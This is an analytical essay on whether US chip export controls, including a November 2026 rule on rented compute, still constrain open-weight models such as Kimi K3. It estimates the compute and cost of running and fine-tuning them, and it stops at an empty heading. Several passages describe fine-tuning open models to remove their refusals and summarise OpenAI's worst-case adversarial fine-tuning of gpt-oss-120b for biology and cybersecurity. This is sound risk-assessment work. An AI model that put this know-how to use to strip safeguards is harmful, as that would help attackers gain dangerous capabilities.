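# Whether compute controls still bind once capable model weights are public

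## What compute controls restrict, and what publishing weights changes

Compute controls restrict who may buy, receive or rent the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. "Compute" means the processing work that chips do, or their capacity to do it. Export controls are the main kind. The United States, home to Nvidia and other leading chip designers, has required licences to sell such chips to China since October 2022. In November 2026 it extended the requirement to data centres abroad that rent large numbers of these chips to Chinese companies.

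During the same years, a number of developers, many of them Chinese, published capable models for anyone to download. People who download a model can run it on any suitable chips they have, without going through a licensing office. Whether chip controls can still limit the use of such a model depends largely on how many chips each use requires and how many people can still get under the rules.

### Weights, training and inference

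A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that a fairly short program combines with an encoded form of the user's text. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, but even a very large set fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

Training produces the numbers that make up a model's weights. The developer starts with random weights and has the model predict the next token (a short word or part of one) in a text. A program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold most of what the model can do. During inference, the model uses the finished weights to process a prompt and compute one token, then adds that token to the text and computes the next. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer, even if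 the developer later regrets releasing it.

The unit for counting this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Two approximations, both standard in the field, give the totals:

- training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
- inference FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

"Parameters" is another word for weights, and the active ones are those the model uses for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, now the common design for large models, each token passes through only a small share of the weights. The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per active weight. Training adds a second pass that works out how much each weight contributed to the error. That pass takes about twice as much compute as the first, raising the 2 to 6. Both formulas omit the extra compute that very long texts require, as well as memory, which matters a good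 deal to anyone with only a few chips. They are still good enough for comparing uses that differ by factors of thousands or millions.

Training a hypothetical model with 40 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick for data-centre chips, performs at most about 10^15 FLOP a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent of that speed, a realistic rate for training, a single H100 would need about 285 years. Generating a 1,000-token answer with the finished model would take 8 × 10^13 FLOP, which the same chip could perform in less than a tenth of a second at top speed.

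Setting the two formulas equal cancels the active parameters, which shows that a training run uses as much compute as processing three times the tokens the model trained on. For the invented model, that is 45 trillion tokens, or 45 billion answers. No single user comes close to that, but a company that serves a billion answers a day gets there in a month and a half. Inference as a whole can therefore use more compute than training, even though each answer uses very little.

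Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a comparatively small set of examples, for instance to specialise it or remove its refusals. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The compute for both is calculated the same way as for the original training run, but with far fewer tokens or a smaller model.

### Why chips looked governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for governing AI through its chips and attributes four properties to compute.

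- **Detectability.** Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings with conspicuous power supplies. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before anyone counts the cooling.
- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, and while one user occupies it another cannot.
- **Quantifiability.** An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth.
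- **Supply chain concentration.** The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only ASML builds, and Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors when the paper appeared.

They argue that chips are easier to govern than data, algorithms, talent or finished models, but they do not claim that detection is easy. An operator can hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and finding one does not reveal which models run in it.

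Sastry and colleagues rate trained models as harder to govern than compute, with low detectability and quantifiability, medium excludability and high supply chain concentration. The two higher ratings make sense for a private model, since few companies can train at the frontier and each can guard its servers, but neither holds once the weights are public. Anyone who has the file can then copy it at almost no cost without depriving anyone else of it, and those copies remain even if the developer deletes the original. The small number of companies able to train the model no longer limits access, because people can get it elsewhere. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm as an earlier example of the same difficulty.

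The difficulty of controlling models after release was one of the reasons people favoured chip controls. Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on the use of models cannot be enough, because a single copy runs on relatively little compute, copies spread through publication or theft, and no regulator could find them all. This is an argument for acting earlier, during training, when the model still needs a cluster that a regulator can detect.

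By that reasoning, a government that controls the chips has some say over whether a new model is built, because training it requires a cluster. Once a model has been trained and its weights published, chip controls can restrict only the compute that people need to run it, alter it or learn from it. Sastry and colleagues expected compute governance to be weaker over small deployments, especially where weights are freely available, but thought it could still help identify the actors with the largest capacity for inference.

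### The US rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first chip rules on 7 October 2022. They cut off Chinese organisations' purchases of the chips most relevant to AI and of much of the equipment for making such chips. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rules to also require a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations), wherever the chips were going. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) reports that BIS restated this requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026, after doubts had grown about whether it still applied to subsidiaries abroad.

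Under the 2023 wording, a Chinese company could not lawfully buy the best chips, but it appeared free to rent time on them in someone else's data centre, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand moved up the ranking of the largest AI chip importers.

The Biden administration tried a much broader scheme in its last days. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions and country limits. It also put model weights under export control for the first time. As Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains, the control applied to closed-weight models that had taken 10^26 or more operations to train, nearly 28 times the total for the invented model above. BIS would have presumptively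 denied applications to export such weights outside the United States and 18 partner countries.

Open-weight models were exempt, whatever their size. The exemption fits an older principle of US export law, which leaves published material outside its scope. A company could therefore have posted a model's weights for the whole world without a licence, but it would have needed one to send an equally capable closed model to a single customer in India, and BIS would have refused it by default.

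In the end, neither company had to do anything. Most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. The older chip controls stayed in place, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). BIS also warned suppliers that renting out compute to train models for Chinese companies was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses, but it set no numerical limit on such rentals.

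In January 2026 BIS loosened the policy for China itself, moving a class of chips that includes Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (BIS, 2026). Chips qualify for this review if their total processing performance (TPP) is under 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below a set figure. TPP, the measure of chip power in US export rules, is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Sellers still have to apply for a license. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists conditions including proof of sufficient supply in the United States, third-party testing there, and safeguards on who uses the chips remotely.

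### The November 2026 rule on rented compute

Ten months later BIS released an interim final rule to address the rental gap. Such a rule takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments, and this one came into force on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Rented chips abroad supply an estimated 24 per cent of China's AI compute, according to an Institute for Progress figure in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

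Under the rule's core provision, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of compute to or for certain companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). These are companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. The D:5 group has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. An H100 has about 15,800 TPP, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure for H100s or H200s.

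WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new threshold notably low and notes that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence as a low-volume order. That allowance was 26,900,000 TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s, though it counted chips delivered, while the new threshold counts compute that customers can use. The threshold looks less tight when measured by the training it allows. At 40 per cent of top speed, 750 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 FLOP a second. They could train the invented model in about four and a half months, but would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

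BIS anticipated some of the ways around the limit. It counts sites that share workloads as one system together, as "linked data centers". The words "to or for" extend the rule to middlemen. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule applies when a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. If a foreign data centre will not tell its supplier who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. But the limit applies separately to each data centre or linked group, so a company could apparently rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators. Systems that only rank or recommend products and content are also exempt, provided that the exporter reports the arrangement.

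Operators that already rent out more than the threshold to such companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS decides licence applications case by case.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the buyer is, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved parties, while Morrison Foerster and WilmerHale list only the five. The rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. This removes from the export regulations the 10^26 threshold for closed models, which BIS never enforced.

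Lawyers disagree with BIS about how much of this was already law. BIS holds that its 2023 wording always covered a Chinese company that used more than half of a foreign data centre's compute, and it invites firms that read the wording more narrowly to report themselves. WilmerHale notes that BIS's earlier general advice on cloud computing was the opposite, that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the export regulations. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. A court challenge seems plausible.

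The rule stands for now. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2 December 2026) and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (3 December 2026) describe the same threshold and the same five countries. The threshold may change, because comments are open until 19 January 2027 and Morrison Foerster is urging companies to comment on it in particular.

### Who meets no control

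Each of these rules defines its targets by country or company. Sastry and colleagues explain that governments restrict the users they consider risky because they have no reliable way to monitor what a chip is doing after it is sold, and they accept that this also hinders those users' harmless work. The rules therefore miss dangerous users outside the listed places. A person in France or Texas needs no licence from BIS to buy or rent a few H100s for running a downloaded model.

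Importers of data-centre chips do face a control in some countries. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the licence requirement already covered deliveries to about 40 countries before November, and it now covers five more. But the rules mostly do not restrict consumer gaming chips, and the rental threshold is too high to affect small customers, even Chinese ones. A start-up in Shanghai that rents 50 H100s in Malaysia uses about a fifteenth of the amount that triggers the new licence. Leaving out small users is partly deliberate. Sastry and colleagues recommended that compute governance exclude small-scale computing, to protect privacy and ordinary economic activity.

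Nearly everyone can still get a few chips under the controls, and even the companies the controls target can rent up to about 750 H100s. Whether the controls still bind once a model's weights are public depends on which uses of the model need more compute than that.

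## How much compute it takes to run a published model

A single H100 running a downloaded model could answer tens of thousands of questions an hour if arithmetic were the only limit. In practice, users run out of memory long before they run out of arithmetic capacity, so the number of chips a model needs depends mostly on how much memory each chip has.

### Memory, bandwidth and arithmetic

A chip can compute quickly only on weights stored in the fast memory attached to it. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of this memory, an H200 has 141 GB, and the newer B300 has 288 GB. If the weights do not fit on one chip, the operator splits them across several. The chips then have to exchange results for every token, which requires fast links between them.

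The space a model's weights take up depends on their precision, the number of bits used to store each one. At 16 bits, a common precision for training, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 5.6 terabytes (TB), which requires 40 H200s even with nothing else in their memory. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, known as quantisation, reduces this to about 1.4 TB. Rounding loses information, and careless rounding after training can make a model noticeably worse. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, instead rounds the weights during the later stages of training, so that the model adapts to the less precise numbers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the documentation for a 2025 model, claims that this doubled the speed without loss of quality, but the company made the measurement itself.

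The memory also has to hold intermediate results, which most models store for every token of the prompt and the answer so far. The memory needed for them grows with the length of the text and the number of people using the model at once.

Once everything fits, the next limit is memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data from its memory to its processing units. The chips have to read every active weight to generate a token, and because each token depends on the one before it, they have to read the weights again for the next. Each weight needs only one multiplication and one addition, so the processing units spend most of their time idle until data arrives.

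In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component picks a few groups of weights, called "experts", for each token, and the chips read only those. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory. Such a model can therefore use little compute per token and still need a machine with a very large memory.

Operators have two main ways to produce more tokens each time the hardware reads the model's weights from memory. They can process many users' requests together, so that one pass through the weights produces a token for each user. They can also have a small, fast model draft several tokens and the large model check them all in one pass, a method called speculative decoding. Arithmetic becomes the limit only when each reading of the weights is used to process many tokens, as in a busy commercial service or when the model takes in a long prompt, whose tokens are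 all available at the start.

### Kimi K3 on sixteen chips

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. According to the model's documentation, *Kimi K3*, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. Most of its layers have 896 experts and use 16 of them at a time. At launch, Moonshot AI said K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest closed models of the time, but beat the other models in the company's tests.

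The weights take up about 1.56 TB, somewhat more than 4 bits each would suggest. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, Moonshot left several parts out of the rounding, including the attention layers (which relate each token to the earlier text) and two shared experts that process every token. The published dimensions of the model show how this adds up:

- The selectable experts hold about 2.72 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, plus a scaling number for every block of 32, they take up about 1.45 TB.
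- Everything else comes to about 55 billion parameters, which at 16 bits take up about 0.11 TB.

To process a single token, K3 uses all 55 billion of its 16-bit parameters and about 49 billion of its 4-bit ones. The chips therefore read about 137 GB and perform about 2 × 10^11 FLOP. AMD rates its MI355X chip at 8 TB of memory reads and 10.1 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. Eight of these chips could read 137 GB in about 2 milliseconds and do the arithmetic in about 3 microseconds. Arithmetic with the 16-bit parameters is slower, but even if all the arithmetic ran at a quarter of the advertised speed, the reading would take about 200 times as long.

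The 1.56 TB determines the smallest sensible machine. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published by vLLM, a widely used program for running models, recommends eight B300s or eight MI355Xs and notes that the model barely fits in a single Nvidia server of eight B300s. Running it on the slightly older B200 takes at least 16.

Within about a day of the release, a user tried running K3 on older chips, using two servers with eight H200s each. The user posted a report on Moonshot AI's page at Hugging Face, a site where developers publish weights. vLLM failed at first because of a memory bug, but another program, SGLang, loaded about 103 GB of weights onto each chip and was ready in 13 minutes. It produced 16.8 tokens a second for a single request and about 147 a second in total for 54 simultaneous requests. The remaining memory had room for about 309,000 tokens of conversation across all users, less than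 a third of what K3 can accept in one prompt.

At 16.8 tokens a second, text appears faster than most people read it, but K3 always writes out its reasoning first, so answers take longer to arrive than this speed suggests. The speed is also low for sixteen H200s, which in theory have enough bandwidth for more than 500 tokens a second. The user attributes the shortfall to converting the 4-bit weights, which H200s cannot compute on directly, and traffic between the two servers probably slows it down too. On 16 GB300s, which can compute on 4-bit numbers directly, vLLM measured 118 tokens a second for one user, and speculative decoding raised this to 370.

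The chips' arithmetic units were almost idle throughout. Generating a million tokens with K3 takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, which one H200 could perform in three and a half minutes at top speed. The user's 16 chips, running at 147 tokens a second, would take nearly two hours.

One post by an anonymous user is weak evidence, but others have since run K3 on the same chips. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on H200* reports 35 configurations that the firm tested on 7 August 2026, all with vLLM. The recipe in vLLM's *Kimi K3* now marks the H200 as verified, on two servers. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* lists more hardware, 32 H200s for one copy.

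Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more chips with fast links between them. Hyperstack, a cloud company, explains that K3 runs more efficiently when more chips can exchange data at high speed. A large cluster produces more tokens per chip, which matters to a company with many customers, but K3 can run on fewer chips.

Raymond (2026) estimates in the Japanese outlet ASCII that a system with 12 to 16 H200s costs 100 to 200 million yen, roughly a million dollars (*2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要?*). He considers this unrealistic for individuals but feasible for companies and research institutes.

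Sixteen H200s, enough to run one copy of K3, add up to about 253,000 TPP, or 2 per cent of the export rules' 12-million-TPP threshold. A Chinese company could rent enough H200s in one foreign data centre to run 47 copies before its supplier needed a licence. If it followed Moonshot's advice and used clusters of 64, it could still rent 11 clusters.

TPP is also an odd measure here because it reflects arithmetic performance, while the number of copies that fit depends on memory. An H100 has the same TPP as an H200 but little more than half the memory. ZimaSpace's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally* lists SGLang layouts for K3 that use 32 H100s or 16 H200s, so the same threshold allows only 23 copies on H100s but 47 on H200s. BIS's January 2026 policy on sales to China also limits memory bandwidth, but the rental threshold uses only TPP.

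### From one server to one graphics card

Most open models are much smaller than K3. Kimi K2 Thinking, from 2025, has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. At 4 bits, its weights need 500 GB or somewhat more, so a single server with eight H200s (1,128 GB) can hold them with plenty of room left for conversations. Each token takes about 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP, less than a third of what K3 needs. The rental threshold would allow more than 90 such servers.

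Hobbyists run large models on less hardware. Nvidia sells a desktop machine built around its GB10 chip, with 128 GB of memory, for a few thousand dollars. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *Kimi 2.6 and Qwen 3.5-397B -FP8 on 8xGB10 cluster*, a user reports about 25 tokens a second from two linked machines, 30 from four and 35 from eight, apparently with Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. Going from two machines to eight raised the speed by only 40 per cent, presumably because the machines spend so much time waiting for one another. Two machines were still faster than the 16 H200s that ran K3 at 16.8 tokens a second, and cost a tiny fraction as much, though they were running a weaker model.

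An ordinary gaming card can run the smallest useful models. According to GMI Cloud's *Which GPU Clouds Support Kimi K2 and the Latest Open Source LLMs*, Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B takes up about 14 GB at 4 bits, fits on a 16 GB card, and produces 85 tokens a second. GMI Cloud rents out chips and gives no details of the test, but the speed is plausible. The model has only 4 billion active parameters, so at 4 bits the card reads about 2 GB for each token. At 85 tokens a second, that is 170 GB a second, which current gaming cards can manage.

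A model of this size is far less capable than K3. In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tried to estimate how far such models lag behind the frontier. They compared the best open models that fit on one top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 (under $2,500), with the best models of any kind. They found that the models that fit on the card could match the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74 per cent in July 2025, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 per cent in December 2024.

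The real lag may be longer. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the models may do worse in ordinary use. The comparison also depends on quantisation, because EXAONE's 32 billion parameters take up 64 GB at 16 bits and an RTX 5090 has only 32 GB. Rounding the parameters to make the model fit may reduce its accuracy.

The estimate is also more than a year old. As of 26 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of the group's work in this area, had no newer estimate for consumer hardware, but it did have newer ones for open models of any size. In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated from its index of general capability that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January.

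Gaming cards may not have kept up equally well. Open models stayed close to the frontier partly by growing, and K3's weights are now almost 50 times as large as an RTX 5090's memory. Small models have improved too, but Epoch AI has not published a new comparison, so "about a year" is the best available figure and may be too low.

### Renting chips, or buying answers

Users can rent the hardware to run K3 instead of buying it. Google Cloud has published instructions for running K3 on 16 rented GB200s, and the cloud company Lambda describes a deployment on 16 rented chips. At an assumed price of $3 an hour per H200, 16 of them cost $48 an hour, or about $1,150 a day. A small company could afford to run a private copy of K3 at that price, as could an individual with some savings and a specific job to do.

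Renting a whole cluster is wasteful for a few answers, however. At 147 tokens a second, those chips would produce about 530,000 tokens an hour, so a million tokens would cost about $90, or nearly $800 if the chips handled only one request at a time. SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. It can charge so much less partly because it has enough customers to keep large batches running all the time.

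Companies other than Moonshot can also host K3 under the terms of its licence, according to Digital Trends, and anyone who pays them can use the model without knowing anything about chips. At $15 per million tokens, a 1,000-token answer costs 1.5 cents.

People who buy answers this way give up some of what public weights offer, because the host can read their requests, refuse them, or close their accounts. A customer who rents bare chips and installs the model on them has more privacy, because the cloud company does not normally see the prompts. Renting still leaves a payment record and usually a name, which only people who own the hardware avoid.

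The price of a given level of ability has also fallen quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell by more than a factor of ten between April 2023 and March 2025, though unevenly across tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The cost of reaching a score is the more useful measure, because a low price per token can hide how many more tokens models use per question when they reason at length. The study attributes the decline to economic forces, better hardware and more efficient algorithms.

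The newest models have not become cheaper to use in the same way. *The Price of Progress* also points out that much of the recent progress on difficult benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. Both sets of figures end in 2025. If the price of the same work has kept falling at the same rate, work that costs $15 with K3 in mid-2026 will cost $1.50 to $3 a year later, probably with a smaller model.

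Chip controls could slow this decline where they make hardware scarcer, but they cannot easily stop it, because part of it comes from software and better training methods. These also help people who keep using the chips they already have.

### Whom the hardware bar excludes

One objection is that publishing K3 changes little for most people, since they cannot run it. Digital Trends similarly argues that an ordinary PC cannot hold K3, so the first to offer it widely will probably be cloud companies and other big firms. On this view, the size of the best open models partly limits who can use them, as access rules do for closed models.

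This argument has some merit, because a person with one gaming card cannot run K3 at a useful speed, and compressing it further does not help much. Raymond mentions that volunteers posted quantised versions soon after the release, but Moonshot had already reduced most of the weights to 4 bits. Even at 2 bits, K3 would need about 700 GB and would probably lose quality.

A patient user might keep the weights in ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper than the memory on AI chips but much slower. One person in a discussion on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page wondered about using a workstation with 1 TB of ordinary memory and two graphics cards for the most heavily used experts. The full weights would need a server with closer to 2 TB, which costs far more than a normal PC. If the server's memory could deliver 400 GB a second, reading 137 GB for each token would take a third of a second, limiting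 output to about three tokens a second. This is too slow for conversation but would produce roughly 80,000 tokens overnight. ZimaSpace cautions that a machine that can load the model may still not run it reliably.

So the hardware requirement mainly excludes individuals and small groups who want K3's level of ability, have much less than a million dollars, and cannot or will not leave a record with a cloud company. It does not exclude governments, universities, medium-sized companies, or criminals willing to rent under a false name. For most of those excluded, the obstacle is the price of the hardware rather than export controls.

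How long the exclusion lasts depends on how quickly small models catch up. If Epoch AI's upper estimate of 12 months still holds, a model that runs on a single gaming card will match K3's benchmark scores by about July 2027, and perhaps earlier, since K3 was somewhat behind the frontier when it came out. The exclusion could easily last longer, because K3's main selling point is long programming and research tasks. These need a lot of memory for the conversation as well as for the weights, and a small model with good test scores may still fail at them.

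By then the best open models will presumably be better and larger again, and people with one card will still be behind. That hardly matters for some purposes, because if a certain level of ability is enough to do serious harm, it remains enough after better models appear. Hardware requirements only delay the point at which a model with that ability fits on a $2,500 card.

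## How much compute it takes to fine-tune a published model

People who download a model can fine-tune it as well as run it. The compute needed for fine-tuning depends on how many tokens the training examples contain, how many weights the training changes, and whether the model has to generate its own training text.

### Full fine-tuning and adapters

In full fine-tuning, every weight can change, and the formula for the original training applies unchanged. Take a model the size of Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, and 100 million tokens of examples, about as much text as several hundred books:

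6 × 104 billion × 100 million ≈ 6.2 × 10^19 FLOP

One H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed would finish the fine-tuning in about 43 hours. At $3 an hour, that costs roughly $130.

Small operators may not reach 40 per cent of their chips' top speed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens in about 17 hours on two H200s. By the formula, this is 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, so the chips ran at about a tenth of their top speed. At that rate, the K3-sized job would take about 170 hours and still cost only about $500.

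Memory is the bigger obstacle. A common setup for full fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes per parameter:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient, the direction and size of the correction
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, so that tiny corrections do not vanish in rounding
- 8 bytes for two running averages that keep the corrections steady

Every parameter needs these 16 bytes, including parameters in idle experts. For 2.8 trillion parameters, this comes to about 45 TB, nearly 30 times the size of the K3 download. It would fill 318 H200s and leave no room for intermediate results. Trainers often save space by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when needed. This is largely why the original training of O'Brien and colleagues' models took 8.3 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6.

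In theory, 318 H200s could do the arithmetic for the 100 million tokens in less than ten minutes. The fine-tuner needs that many for their memory. Renting them costs about $950 an hour, and loading the model and fixing failed attempts will probably cost more than the training itself. Together the chips have about 5 million TPP, or 42 per cent of the 12-million-TPP threshold. H100s have less memory, so the job needs about 560 of them, which total three quarters of the threshold. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips in a single foreign data centre to fine-tune all of K3 without its supplier needing a licence for that service.

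Most people would instead use an adapter, a small set of new weights trained while the original weights stay frozen. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), places two thin matrices beside a large one and adds their output to its own. An 8,000 by 8,000 matrix holds 64 million numbers. Two matrices of 8,000 by 16 and 16 by 8,000 hold 256,000 in total, or 0.4 per cent as many.

Only the adapter's thin matrices need gradients and running averages, and the frozen weights can stay at 4 bits. If the adapter had 0.4 per cent as many parameters as K3, it would add about 0.18 TB to the model's 1.56 TB. The sixteen H200s that can run K3 have 2.26 TB of memory, so they could just about train the adapter too. Thirty-two would leave more memory to spare and would still use only 4 per cent of the threshold. Training an adapter also takes about a third less arithmetic than training all the weights,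 because the chips don't have to compute gradients for the frozen ones.

An adapter has less room to store new material than the full model, so it is better suited to small changes than to teaching a large new subject. Many users want only small changes. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that its users increasingly publish their own fine-tuned models and adapters.

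### Reinforcement learning on tasks

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model tries a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. The checker can be a program that tests code or compares a final answer with the correct one. The fine-tuner needs tasks whose results a program can check, but not written solutions.

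When a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, each token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter to generate and 6 to learn from. Suppose a K3-sized model makes 16 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks and writes 20,000 tokens per attempt. That is 3.2 billion tokens and about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, over 40 times as much compute as the fine-tuning example. With the chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed, it would take 1,850 H100-hours and cost about $5,500.

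The real cost would be higher, because memory bandwidth limits how fast the chips can generate text. The 16 H200s that produced 147 tokens a second with K3 would need about 250 days to generate 3.2 billion tokens. Larger clusters are much more efficient, so Moonshot AI's price of $15 per million output tokens, or $48,000 for the whole run, is probably a better guide to the cost. A small company could afford this, and no chip rule would prevent it.

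### What a small budget can add

Extra training can greatly improve a model. In a 2025 article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had additional training in reasoning. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics test. Epoch AI estimates that the additional training took less than 10 per cent of the compute used for GPT-4o's pre-training, its initial training on a very large body of text. Using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have changed the scores very little.

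It is not certain that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, and o1 also writes much longer reasoning before it answers, so part of its improvement over GPT-4o comes from extra inference. DeepSeek's R1-Zero allows a cleaner comparison, because the scores come from the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10 to 71 per cent. According to Epoch AI, the reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

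These amounts are small only compared with pre-training. The figures above don't include Moonshot's training compute for K3, but if the company used 20 trillion tokens, a plausible number for such a model, the total was about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about 200,000 times the compute in the fine-tuning example.

Researchers also dispute what the extra training does. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites a long line of research for the view that pre-training supplies a model's abilities and later training mostly draws them out. Reinforcement learning gives this view some support, because it works by strengthening successful attempts and so can't improve a model that never succeeds. Before reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's base model could already solve about one problem in ten.

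A user who needs correct answers gains a lot when the success rate rises from 10 to 71 per cent, even if the model in some sense already had the ability. Long training may also lead a model to combine steps in ways it would almost never have tried before. Either way, the gains depend on a strong base model, as Epoch AI stresses.

Developers have usually made the easiest improvements to a model before they publish it. GPT-4o and R1-Zero's base model had little or no reasoning training, whereas K3 has already had it. Someone who downloads K3 gets the benefit of that training without having to do it, but has less to gain from repeating it on a small compute budget.

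Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned copies of it to make them as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for chips but could not train such a model from scratch. They compared the copies with the original, three other open models, OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, human experts.

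The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the copy no longer refused to answer. The copy beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was about level with o3 on average across four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit. It answered written questions well but was still worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

In cybersecurity, the training raised scores on professional-level hacking challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. No model, including o3, broke through any of the five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon on promising approaches. Additional training on examples and repeated sampling added no more than four percentage points.

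According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats.

OpenAI had an interest in finding its model safe to release, though it also used its best training methods, which most attackers could not match. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data and simple tools, and that further pre-training on biology might have made the model more capable. They also did not fine-tune the other open models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do.

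Chip controls would not have prevented an attack on this scale. A million dollars buys about 330,000 H100-hours at $3 each, which 750 H100s can supply in less than three weeks. The small amount the model could still learn from that kind of training would have limited the attacker. That limit is reassuring only if the original model is too weak to be dangerous. K3 is much stronger than gpt-oss, and no comparable study of it appears to be public. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued, even small open models could reach the High level.

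### When gains take heavy reinforcement learning

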